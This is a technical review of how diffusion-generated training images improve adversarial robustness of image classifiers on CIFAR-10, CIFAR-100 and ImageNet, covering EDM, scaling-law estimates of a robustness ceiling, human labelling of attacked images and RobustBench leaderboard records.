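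The gain in the last row is harder to explain. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the pixels of each class, which produces blurry patches of colour, and still gained 0.93 points. They attributed this to their coverage condition, since a Gaussian gives every possible image some probability, but a million draws have practically no chance of including a sharp photograph. The gain is also only 2.4 times the standard deviation across ten baseline runs and comes from the best of several mixing proportions, so it may be partly luck or a general regularising effect.

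A controlled test gives better evidence that coverage matters. Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN's images as the real distribution, so they could vary coverage exactly. They used Gaussian images for 99% of the training set and drew the other 1% from a growing number of BigGAN's ten classes. Robust accuracy on new BigGAN images rose with the number of classes. With all ten, the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy was 17.4 points higher than the ResNet-18's, which fits the prediction that a large network can compensate for a poor generator if coverage is sufficient.

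### Variety and memorisation

More varied images should also make memorisation harder. In Rebuffi and colleagues' baseline, the network trained on each real image 400 times, with new attacks and crops. With generated data, training lasted twice as long but used each real image about 240 times and each generated one about 28 times. After the learning-rate drop, robust accuracy stayed stable only with the DDPM images. It still fell with BigGAN or VDVAE images, although both generators improved the best result by more than a point.

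Preventing robust overfitting cannot fully explain the six-point gain from DDPM images. Rebuffi and colleagues stopped their baseline early, so they measured the gain against its best checkpoint, before most of the damage from overfitting. CutMix also prevented overfitting, but without weight averaging its best accuracy was about the same as the baseline's. With weight averaging it added three points, half as much as the DDPM images. Stable training makes averaging more useful because the average then combines many good versions of the network. The rest of the gain must come from something in the generated images that patches of existing photographs do not provide.

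The pseudo-labels are an unlikely source of the gain. When Gowal and colleagues used a labelling network with only 74.47% clean accuracy, the WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% when they used the accurate one. Coverage and variety are difficult to separate because the DDPM was best at both, possibly because of its built-in assumptions. No experiment in these papers varied the generator's assumptions while keeping sample coverage fixed.

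### When generated data help and when they harm

Results for ordinary training are mixed. *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (2025) cites promising results, but also studies that question whether generated images are any better than some of the generator's own training data. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) tested four generators and four classifiers on six datasets, training every generator only on the classifier's training images. Clean accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. On both CIFAR datasets, the most accurate classifier gained the least. Ordinary augmentation with the same number of training steps matched most of the largest gains.

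They also derived an upper bound on how far a classifier's error can exceed the best possible for its architecture. With n real images and α generated images for each real one, its two main terms are roughly

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,d_{TV} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\alpha)\,n}}$$

Here $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The first term grows with the mismatch between them, and the second shrinks as the dataset gets larger. Adding a million generated images to 50,000 real ones reduces the second term from about 0.0045 to 0.0010, so the sum falls only if $d_{TV}$ is below about 0.002.

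DDPM images are not nearly that close. Sehwag and colleagues found that even a four-layer network could tell them from real images almost perfectly, so the total variation distance must be close to 1. By this bound, they should be harmful. But when Sehwag and colleagues let an attacker slightly alter both kinds of image, even a network trained against the attack could hardly tell them apart. The differences were small enough for the attack to hide, and a robust classifier has to ignore such differences.

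This suggests that robust training needs a different measure of distance. Sehwag and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one must move the generated images in each class to match the distribution of real ones. They proved that the average distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example differs between the two distributions by no more than this amount. If that average is 1.0 on generated images and the Wasserstein distance is 0.3, it is at least 0.7 on real ones. They couldn't compute the Wasserstein distance for images, so they trained a discriminator to tell real images from generated ones and measured how quickly it fails as the attack grows. This ranked seven generators in the same order as the robust accuracy their images produced, with the DDPM first. FID's ranking was off by 1.7 places on average.

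Kua and Song's work offers another reason why generated images help robustness more than ordinary accuracy: robust classifiers have more room to improve before they reach the lowest possible error. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 5% of test images, while a robust one misclassifies more than 40% under attack. By December 2025, all the top adversarially robust models on RobustBench used generated data, according to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025). The best models for ordinary corruptions such as blur used only rule-based augmentation.

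Generated data can still do harm if the generator is poor or its images make up too much of the training data. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) predicts that test error first falls and then rises as the share of synthetic data increases. The best share depends on the quality of the images. It was 20% for Gowal and colleagues' blurry Gaussian images, and robustness fell when these made up more than half of each batch. Rebuffi and colleagues used 70% for DDPM images. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) warns that a classifier can learn a generator's artefacts, so accuracy stops improving as the amount of data grows.

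Xing and colleagues showed how the weight given to added images affects a classifier for planes and cars. They trained it on 1,000 labelled images plus added images, of which half showed planes or cars and half showed unrelated things. With equal weights for labelled and added images, robust accuracy was 78.5% with 200 added images, 76.1% with 2,000 and 86.2% with 18,000. Using the best weight for the added images raised it to 79.6% with 2,000 and 87.5% with 18,000.

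## Leaderboard records with images from a better diffusion model

By early 2023, all the top CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench that used no outside photographs had trained on images from DDPM, a diffusion model from 2020. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues replaced these with images from a newer diffusion model, EDM, and kept the rest of an existing TRADES recipe nearly unchanged. Their largest network reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, 4.6 points above the previous best. Better images explain only part of the improvement, because the researchers also obtained the labels differently and smoothed them.

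### How EDM makes an image

EDM stands for "elucidating diffusion model". In *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) observed that researchers had derived each diffusion model from theory as a single package, which made it hard to change one part alone. They separated the parts, such as the noise levels used in training and the steps taken in sampling, and improved each one individually.

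Sampling starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level σ to zero. At each level, the network estimates the clean image D(x, σ) hidden in the noisy image x, and this estimate sets the direction of the next step:

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma}=\frac{x-D(x,\sigma)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 10.5 at σ = 10 and the network estimates its clean value as 0.5. The slope is then 1, so lowering σ to 6 takes the pixel to 6.5. A simple sampler would continue from there. EDM's sampler first runs the network again at the new point. If the estimate is now 0.8, the slope there is 0.95, and the sampler retakes the step from 10.5 with the average of the two slopes, which gives 6.6. The correction doubles the work per step, but about 20 steps are enough, compared with up to a thousand for DDPM.

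The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. When generating CIFAR-10 images without class labels, EDM has an FID of 1.97 and DDPM has an FID of 3.17. Wang and colleagues could not tell the two models' images apart by eye, so it was not obvious that a classifier would benefit from the difference.

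### From five million images to a training batch

For the main CIFAR-10 experiments, Wang and colleagues used a public, class-conditional copy of EDM, which takes a class as input and generates an image of that class. It was trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. They generated 500,000 images per class and scored each one with an ordinary WRN-28-10 classifier that had 96.15% clean accuracy. They kept the 20% of images in each class that the classifier was most confident about, one million in total. For larger sets, they used every generated image.

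Real images made up 30% of each training batch, or 20% when there were more than a million generated images, and generated images made up the rest. An epoch still meant 50,000 images, so it took the same time however many generated images were available.

Wang and colleagues then trained the network with TRADES at β = 5, using ten-step PGD, weight averaging and a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴. They held back 1,024 training images and kept the checkpoint that did best on them under PGD-40.

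Most of this recipe came from Rebuffi and colleagues, including the selection from five million images and the 3:7 mix. But Wang and colleagues labelled each image with the class they had specified when generating it with EDM, rather than with a classifier. They also dropped CutMix, used a lower initial learning rate and added label smoothing of 0.1, which Rebuffi and colleagues do not mention in their detailed description of their settings.

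### The records

These are the results for the WRN-70-16. "Outside data" means real photographs from beyond the dataset's own training set.

| Dataset and threat model | Previous best, no outside data | Previous best, outside data | New model, AutoAttack | New model, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.11% | 66.58% | 70.69% | 93.25% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 80.42% | 82.32% | 84.86% | 95.54% |
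| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.64% | 36.88% | 42.67% | 75.22% |

All three models were trained on 50 million generated images and beat even the models trained on outside photographs. The model that held the previous CIFAR-10 record without outside data was trained on 100 million DDPM images, with the same network, batch size and number of epochs.

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 88.74% for the earlier record holder to 92.44% for Wang and colleagues' best WRN-28-10. An ordinarily trained WRN-28-10 on RobustBench has 94.78%, so adversarial training now lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points instead of about ten. This is good evidence that the older networks lost accuracy mainly because they had too little data. The comparison slightly understates the loss from adversarial training, since the ordinary network had no generated images to learn from.

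On SVHN, a WRN-28-10 with 50 million generated images reached 64.01%, up from 61.09%.

The TinyImageNet record, 31.30% robust accuracy with a WRN-28-10, used images from an EDM trained on the full ImageNet. The previous best result, 26.66%, had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair. When Wang and colleagues trained EDM on TinyImageNet alone, robust accuracy was 23.40%, compared with 21.56% for a model with no generated images. Most of the record's ten-point gain over that model therefore depended on ImageNet.

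### Where ten points came from

The best WRN-28-10 of Rebuffi and colleagues had 60.73% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, ten points below the new record. Wang and colleagues' results include enough intermediate models to trace most of the difference:

| Network | Generated images | Batch size | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 1,024 | 800 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
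| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, EDM | 1,024 | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | 5 million, EDM | 1,024 | 800 | 91.87% | 65.53% |
| WRN-28-10 | 5 million, EDM | 2,048 | 1,600 | 92.16% | 66.34% |
| WRN-28-10 | 50 million, EDM | 2,048 | 1,600 | 92.27% | 67.17% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | 1,024 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Switching from DDPM to EDM added 3.2 points with the same network, number of images, batch size and epochs. More images, larger batches and longer training together added another 3.2. The larger network added most of the last 3.5 points. It was also trained for more epochs, but going from 1,600 to 2,400 epochs on the small network had added only 0.2 points.

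Doubling both the batch size and the number of epochs keeps the number of weight updates at about 39,000. The resulting 0.8-point gain with five million images therefore came from using twice as many images per update.

The paper's main claim rests on the 3.2 points gained by switching generators, but Wang and colleagues' ablations suggest that better images account for somewhat less than that. For these, they trained WRN-28-10 networks for 400 epochs with a batch size of 512, each network on a million images from a different source. The older model in this table is a diffusion model from 2021, not DDPM itself.

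| Source of the million images | FID | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, simple sampler | 10.06 | 86.97% | 60.53% |
| Older model, EDM's correction step and time steps | 4.03 | 87.82% | 61.29% |
| Older model, all of EDM's sampling choices | 2.98 | 88.09% | 61.46% |
| EDM without class input | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |
| EDM with class input | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |

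Class conditioning raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points and clean accuracy by 1.4. It slightly improved the FID and also replaced labels predicted by a classifier with the labels used to generate the images. This experiment can't separate the effects of those two changes.

Label smoothing added another 0.5 points. Without it, EDM's class-conditional images gave 62.83%. If Rebuffi and colleagues didn't use label smoothing, and if the effects add up, class conditioning and label smoothing account for 1.4 of the 3.2 points, and other differences account for the remaining 1.8.

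Some of those 1.8 points may come from the learning rate or other small differences between the two recipes. In the table, replacing the older model's best images, whose FID is close to DDPM's, with EDM's unlabelled images added 1.0 point. Better image quality alone therefore probably adds between one and two points.

Another comparison is with the group's own 2022 model, which was trained on a million DDPM images with the squared-error loss, also for 400 epochs with batches of 512. With EDM images, Wang and colleagues scored 1.8 points higher on both the WRN-28-10 and the WRN-70-16, even though they had returned to the ordinary TRADES loss.

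The record is still valid, because class conditioning uses only the labels that came with the training set and label smoothing adds almost no computation. But swapping in EDM's images and changing nothing else would probably give a gain of less than 3.2 points.

### Image quality and robustness

Varying the number of sampling steps changes the quality of the images while the generator stays the same. Wang and colleagues generated a new million images for each setting and trained a WRN-28-10 on each:

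| Sampling steps | FID, with class input | AutoAttack | FID, without class input | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24% | 2.00 | 62.31% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 30 | 1.86 | 63.25% | 1.99 | 62.33% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

For both versions of the generator, FID and robustness were best at 20 steps and worsened slightly but steadily from there to 40. The differences from 15 steps up are small. Robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points over five runs with the 20-step images, so a gap of 0.1 points between two single runs is weak evidence of a real difference. The steady trend across both versions is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

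Wang and colleagues concluded from this that a low FID leads to high robustness. That holds reasonably well for a single generator but poorly across different ones. Class-conditional images with an FID of 2.48 gave better robustness than unconditional images with an FID of 1.96. On SVHN, replacing DDPM with EDM lowered the FID from 4.89 to 1.39, a larger drop than on CIFAR-10. But robust accuracy rose by only 0.8 points with a million images and the same batch size and number of epochs. In DeepMind's earlier comparison, StyleGAN2 had a lower FID than DDPM but produced less robust classifiers.

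Selecting images also raised the FID. Rebuffi and colleagues calculated 3.28 for DDPM's raw samples but 6.84 for the million they selected and trained on. Keeping only the images that a classifier labels with high confidence removes unusual ones, so the selected set resembles the real data less. Wang and colleagues compared their generator with the 3.28 figure and did not test whether the selection itself helps.

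Even the poor images from five-step sampling with class input, which had an FID of 35.54, gave 57.78%, more than three points above Wang and colleagues' best result with no generated images.

The same experiment gives another reason not to choose models by their accuracy under PGD. With class input, training on the ten-step images gave the highest accuracy of all under PGD-40, 66.21%, but the second-lowest under AutoAttack.

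### The end of robust overfitting

Rebuffi and colleagues had found that a million DDPM images stopped robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues measured how many EDM images it takes to do the same. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with batches of 512, changing only the size of the generated set. Each run draws a generated image about 14 million times, so the size of the set determines how often each image is repeated.

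| Generated images | Average uses of each | Best epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | +0.15 |
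| 5 million | 2.8 | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% | 0 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | −0.02 |

Without generated images, the network's test accuracy peaked in the first quarter of training and then fell nine points, whereas with 500,000 generated images it peaked at the end. As the generated set grew, accuracy on the training images fell and test accuracy rose, as one would expect if the network was memorising less.

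Training on the real images less often does not by itself prevent overfitting. In every row with generated data, the network trains on each real image about 120 times instead of 400. With 50,000 generated images it still overfits badly, because it trains on each of those 280 times.

Networks trained on the sets of five million or more images did not overfit, even though those images were not selected, so the selection step does not explain why overfitting stopped either. Selection could have explained it, because it keeps the images that a classifier finds easiest, and the Tsinghua group had blamed overfitting on hard ones.

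Beyond 500,000 images the returns are small. A hundred times as many raised robust accuracy by only 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues put this down to the network, which they considered too small to make use of all the data. Training length must be part of the reason too, since a network that draws 14 million images cannot benefit much from having 50 million to choose from. They tested longer training with 20 million images and batches of 2,048. These are the results at the last epoch:

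| Epochs | No generated images | 20 million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44.89% | 63.84% |
| 800 | 44.58% | 65.63% |
| 1,200 | Not tested | 66.60% |
| 1,600 | Not tested | 67.10% |
| 2,000 | Not tested | 67.17% |
| 2,400 | Not tested | 67.30% |

The same small network gained 3.5 points from longer training, so it had not reached its limit at 400 epochs, though it was close by 1,600. The benefit of a larger network also seems to grow with the amount of data. The WRN-70-16 was 2.2 points better than the WRN-28-10 with a million images and identical settings, and 3.5 points better with 50 million images and longer training for both.

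### Settings that changed

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* had found the best settings for CIFAR-10 alone. Several no longer applied once generated images were available.

Early stopping, which had previously added nine points, became unnecessary. Wang and colleagues kept it as a precaution, but in the longer runs the checkpoint it selected was sometimes up to 0.3 points worse than the last one.

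The best batch size rose from 128 to 2,048, the largest they tried. With five million generated images, robust accuracy was 63.90% at 128, 65.21% at 512 and 65.50% at 2,048. The networks in this test probably trained for longer than the stated 400 epochs, because another experiment with five million images, batches of 512 and 400 epochs reached only 64.05%. Every batch size used the same learning rate, so the smaller batches might have done better with a different one.

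With the generated images, augmentation beyond plain cropping and flipping no longer helped. CutMix lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 points, and the four other schemes tested lowered it by 0.05 to 0.5 points. One of the four, IDBH, was designed for adversarial training and is the best of them without generated images. These tests used only the WRN-28-10. Rebuffi and colleagues had found that with half a million outside photographs, CutMix hurt a network of that size but helped a WRN-70-16, so CutMix may still be worth trying on large networks.

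The weight β in TRADES matters less than it used to:

| β | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46% | 62.32% |
| 3 | 91.83% | 63.03% |
| 4 | 91.30% | 63.11% |
| 5 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 6 | 90.77% | 63.23% |
| 8 | 90.25% | 63.19% |

On CIFAR-10 alone, a higher β normally increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Here robustness barely changed between β = 4 and β = 8, so the best value could be anywhere in that range.

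The table also helps answer a question left open by the group's squared-error paper: whether the new loss or the generated data explained why a low β reduced robustness so little. Wang and colleagues used the older KL loss with generated data, and reducing β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered robustness by only 0.2 points. When Yang and colleagues made the same change without generated data, robustness under PGD-10 fell by two points. The generated data therefore seem to be the main reason.

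For all these settings, Wang and colleagues chose the values with the best test accuracy, which slightly favours their results. The effect can't be large, because most differences near the best values are only a few tenths of a point.

### Independent checks

The AutoAttack results are reliable. RobustBench lists the same figures for the released models, and a later attack called MALT lowered the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy under attack only from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one test image in 10,000. In April 2026, that model still ranked first for CIFAR-100 on RobustBench, while the CIFAR-10 model had fallen to fifth.

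Testing released weights does not show that others can reproduce the result by training their own network. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study from Georgia Tech and Intel, used adversarial training with diffusion images to test changes to network architecture. Its unmodified WRN-70-16 reached 65.02% on CIFAR-10 and 37.77% on CIFAR-100. These results agree well with the 65.54% and 38.69% that Wang and colleagues' networks reached with a million images, if the two groups used similar settings. The architectural changes, including a smoother activation function and a different balance of depth and width, added 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100.

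A second attempt fell further short. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) includes a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES on 20 million EDM images for 400 epochs with batches of 512. It had 63.03% robust accuracy and 90.33% clean accuracy, against 64.27% and 91.17% in the original. The 1.2-point gap in robust accuracy is about ten times the variation between runs, so some setting must have differed. One guess is that label smoothing was left out, which would account for much of the difference in clean accuracy and under half of the difference in robustness. The robust accuracy is still well above what Rebuffi and colleagues got from DDPM images with twice as many epochs.

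The images have also helped with certified robustness, where a method proves that no allowed change to an input can alter the prediction. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reused Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 images and again found that a mix with 30% real images worked best. It used a million images chosen at random instead of those classified most confidently, to avoid bias from the classifier used for selection.

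### What the records cost

Wang and colleagues reported their running times on Nvidia A100 processors, from which one can work out the approximate cost of each model:

| Task | Processors | Time | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating 5 million images | 4 | 11 hours | 44 |
| Generating 50 million images | 4 | 4.5 days | 440 |
| Training the WRN-28-10 for 2,400 epochs | 4 | 5.8 days | 550 |
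| Training the WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs | 8 | 13.8 days | 2,650 |

For the CIFAR-10 record, making the images took about a sixth as much computation as training the classifier. The larger network needed almost five times as much training computation as the smaller one and was 3.4 points more robust.

All of this computation happens before the classifier is used, whereas diffusion purification runs a diffusion model on every image it classifies, which increases computation at test time tens of times over. Wang and colleagues pointed out that their own method still needs millions of generated images even for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10, and wrote that much remained to be learned about using diffusion models more efficiently. Repeating most of their experiments would have taken too much computation, so the 70.69% model, like nearly all the others, comes from a single run.

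## How far more data and computation can raise robust accuracy

Wang and colleagues' small network had almost stopped improving by 1,600 epochs, but larger networks trained on more images were still improving. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated the limit of those gains in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset with nearly the same recipe and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly and level off near 90%. They also set a new record of 73.71% under AutoAttack and found that some attacked images fool people too.

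### A formula for the loss

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted theirs using eight wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million weights and datasets of 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from EDM and two newer generators. The researchers varied the number of sampling steps to produce seven levels of image quality, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. Each network trained on each image only once, apart from rare repeats.

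With their fitted numbers, the main version of the law is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images and L the TRADES loss on the test set. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower, and worse images raise it. A straight line then converts the loss to robust accuracy:

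$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

This is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which usually comes out about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

The record network, a WRN-94-16, has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. The table puts these numbers into the formula with an FID of 1.65, the best of the three generators used, and then extrapolates:

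| Case | Network term | Data term | Floor | Loss | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record network | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 0.695 | 73.7% |
| Ten times the weights and ten times the images | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.561 | 0.639 | 77.8% |
| Unlimited weights and images | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| The same with perfect images (FID of 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

Training computation is proportional to the number of weights times the number of images, so the model in the second row required a hundred times as much computation as the one in the first, for a gain of about four points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with perfect images. That is about 700 million times the computation used for their record, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

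The first row is a reasonable check on the formula. It implies an AutoAttack accuracy of about 72.7%, about one percentage point below the real network's result. The real network's training data also included some CIFAR-10 photographs.

The predicted ceiling of 90% accuracy is much less certain. It depends on the gap between the fitted loss floor of 0.48 and the loss of 0.34 at which the conversion line reaches 100% accuracy. Both values are well below any loss the researchers observed. An alternative formula in the same paper, which also fits the worst images, has a floor of 0.52, which gives a ceiling of about 87% on the same line. The law also describes only wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

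### Smaller networks and more images

According to the formula, the best way to use extra computation is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. Wang and colleagues' record network had 267 million weights and trained on 100 million images, counting repeats. By the formula, the best use of the same computation would have been about 93 million weights and 290 million images.

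Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8, a network with 79 million weights, using as much computation as the previous record holder. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with that network's 70.69%, and needs less than a third as much computation to classify an image. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

Better allocation therefore accounts for at most 0.9 of the three points between the two records, and slightly better generators may have contributed to that. The other 2.1 points came with almost seven times as much computation. The exact balance between weights and images isn't critical, since the researchers estimate that halving the recommended network size and compensating with more images takes only about 10% more computation.

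### Attacked images that people misclassify

To test whether something in the images themselves caused the predicted ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues saved the 2,629 attacked test images that their record network got wrong. Three members of the team classified each one and marked their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the unaltered versions. The language model GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

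The people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, about 25 percentage points fewer than for the unaltered versions, and GPT-4 classified 44% of the attacked images correctly. If people classified all the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling predicted by the formula.

That figure includes mistakes the attack didn't cause, since people also misclassified about a tenth of the unaltered pictures. The researchers used a separate rule to decide whether an attack had destroyed the original label. They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters, one of which was GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of those the network got wrong and 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid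 images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In one example, the attack had altered a horse so much that people no longer recognized it.

Invalid images violate the threat model's assumption that the true label survives every allowed change. Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible is a little too strong. Yang and colleagues had found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are separated by much more than twice the largest allowed change, so a function could keep the original label throughout the allowed region around each training image. But that function would sometimes have to label an image "horse" when people see another animal. A score of 100% is therefore a poor target, because a classifier that agreed with people would score lower.

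Excluding the invalid images raises the record network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, which still leaves the network about 17 points behind.

The test is too small to measure the ceiling precisely. All three people were on the team whose hypothesis was being tested, and they saw the attacked version of each picture before the clean one, which may have helped them classify the clean one. The rule for validity is also somewhat arbitrary. With only ten classes, two raters can both guess the right answer by chance, which would make the count of invalid images too low.

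The 7.3% estimate also depends on how the images were selected. AutoAttack chose its changes to fool one network, and attacks on robust networks tend to alter what people see more than attacks on ordinary ones. Nobody tried to fool people with the other 7,371 images. The invalid share of the test set could be higher under an attack aimed at human vision and might be lower under an attack on a different network. There is good evidence that some labels become invalid at 8/255, but 7.3% is a rough estimate from one network and four raters.

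### The leaderboards in 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues' network still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking in April 2026, and their smaller WRN-82-8 was third. The top ten models, or the networks they were built from, had all been trained on generated images. Wang and colleagues' 2023 network still led the CIFAR-100 ranking. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* reported that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024.

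One apparent record did fall to a stronger attack. A 2024 method called MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training by pulling features that lie close to their average value back to that average. This can erase small changes made by an attacker, but it can also erase the gradients that attacks rely on. AutoAttack gave the modified networks higher scores than the originals. Evaluators then attacked them with a smooth stand-in for the modified operation when computing gradients, and all three networks in the table scored below the ones they were built from:

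| Original network | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The robust accuracy of a 2021 entry based on a differential equation had fallen further, from 71.28% to 64.20%. Even in 2024, AutoAttack alone was not enough to confirm a record for a network with unusual operations.

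This makes the ImageNet ranking harder to settle. *VanillaBench* ranks a MeanSparse version of the transformer Swin-L first by AutoAttack alone, with 62.12% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 and 78.80% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, treats a different network as the best on ImageNet. It measured 58.3% for that network and 58.5% for a MeanSparse one, using its own attacks on a sample of 5,000 images, and the difference is too small to rank them. MeanSparse also has the highest AutoAttack score for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 threat model, 87.28%, which is suspect for the same reason.

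Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported the best published CIFAR-10 result, which is higher than any in the April ranking. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, they trained vision transformers on the 50 million images that Wang and colleagues had generated. Their largest model, a ViT-L/2, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack with 95.76% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it reached 44.07%, also above the top result in that ranking.

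Transformers had a reputation for needing more training data than CIFAR-10 provides, and the results without generated images supported this. A smaller ViT-B/2 had 56.9% robust accuracy under PGD-40 when trained only on the real photographs, and 73.8% when 90% of its training images were generated. With generated images alone, its accuracy was only 0.2 points lower than with the 90% mix.

The ViT-L/2 trained for 10,000 epochs, or 500 million images counting repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues' record model used the same total but six times as many different generated images. The transformer still scored 1.3 points higher, so the scaling law for wide residual networks does not limit other architectures. The optimiser also mattered a great deal for the ViT-B/2, which reached 75.06% clean accuracy with the one Wang and colleagues used and 94.35% with a newer one called Lion. Lion barely changed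 the results of a WRN-28-10.

### Learning from the generator's features

Other researchers have tried to learn more from the same data. Huang and colleagues used a diffusion model to guide the classifier's features as well as to supply images. During training, they add a little noise to each clean image and pass it through the frozen diffusion model, which produces a list of internal features $h_{\text{diff}}$. The classifier receives the attacked version of the same image and produces its own features $h_{\text{cls}}$. A small extra network g translates these into the diffusion model's format, and the training loss becomes

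$$L_{\text{adversarial}}-\lambda\cos\big(g(h_{\text{cls}}),\,h_{\text{diff}}\big)$$

with λ = 1.2. The second term rewards the classifier for describing the attacked image as the diffusion model describes the clean one. After training, the researchers discard both the diffusion model and the extra network, so classification takes no longer than before.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Clean accuracy, without → with features | AutoAttack, without → with features |
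|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | None | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 92.21% → 93.26% | 66.41% → 67.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 68.34% → 69.85% | 35.72% → 36.27% |
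| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% → 76.30% | 54.34% → 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% → 76.86% | 54.88% → 55.53% |

On CIFAR-10, the features added 2.4 points of robust accuracy without generated images, but only 0.6 to 1.3 points with a million or more. The images evidently supply some of the same information. Clean accuracy improved in every row, whereas many earlier methods reduced it while increasing robustness.

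Huang and colleagues also tested whether any network trained on noisy images would serve as a guide. They took the same encoder as in the diffusion model and trained it to classify noisy images rather than remove the noise. With this guide, the WRN-28-10 in the second row fell to 62.62%, below its result with no guide. Learning to generate images therefore seems to produce features that learning to classify them does not. Turning the diffusion model's encoder directly into a classifier and training it adversarially worked less well, reaching 55.76% without generated images.

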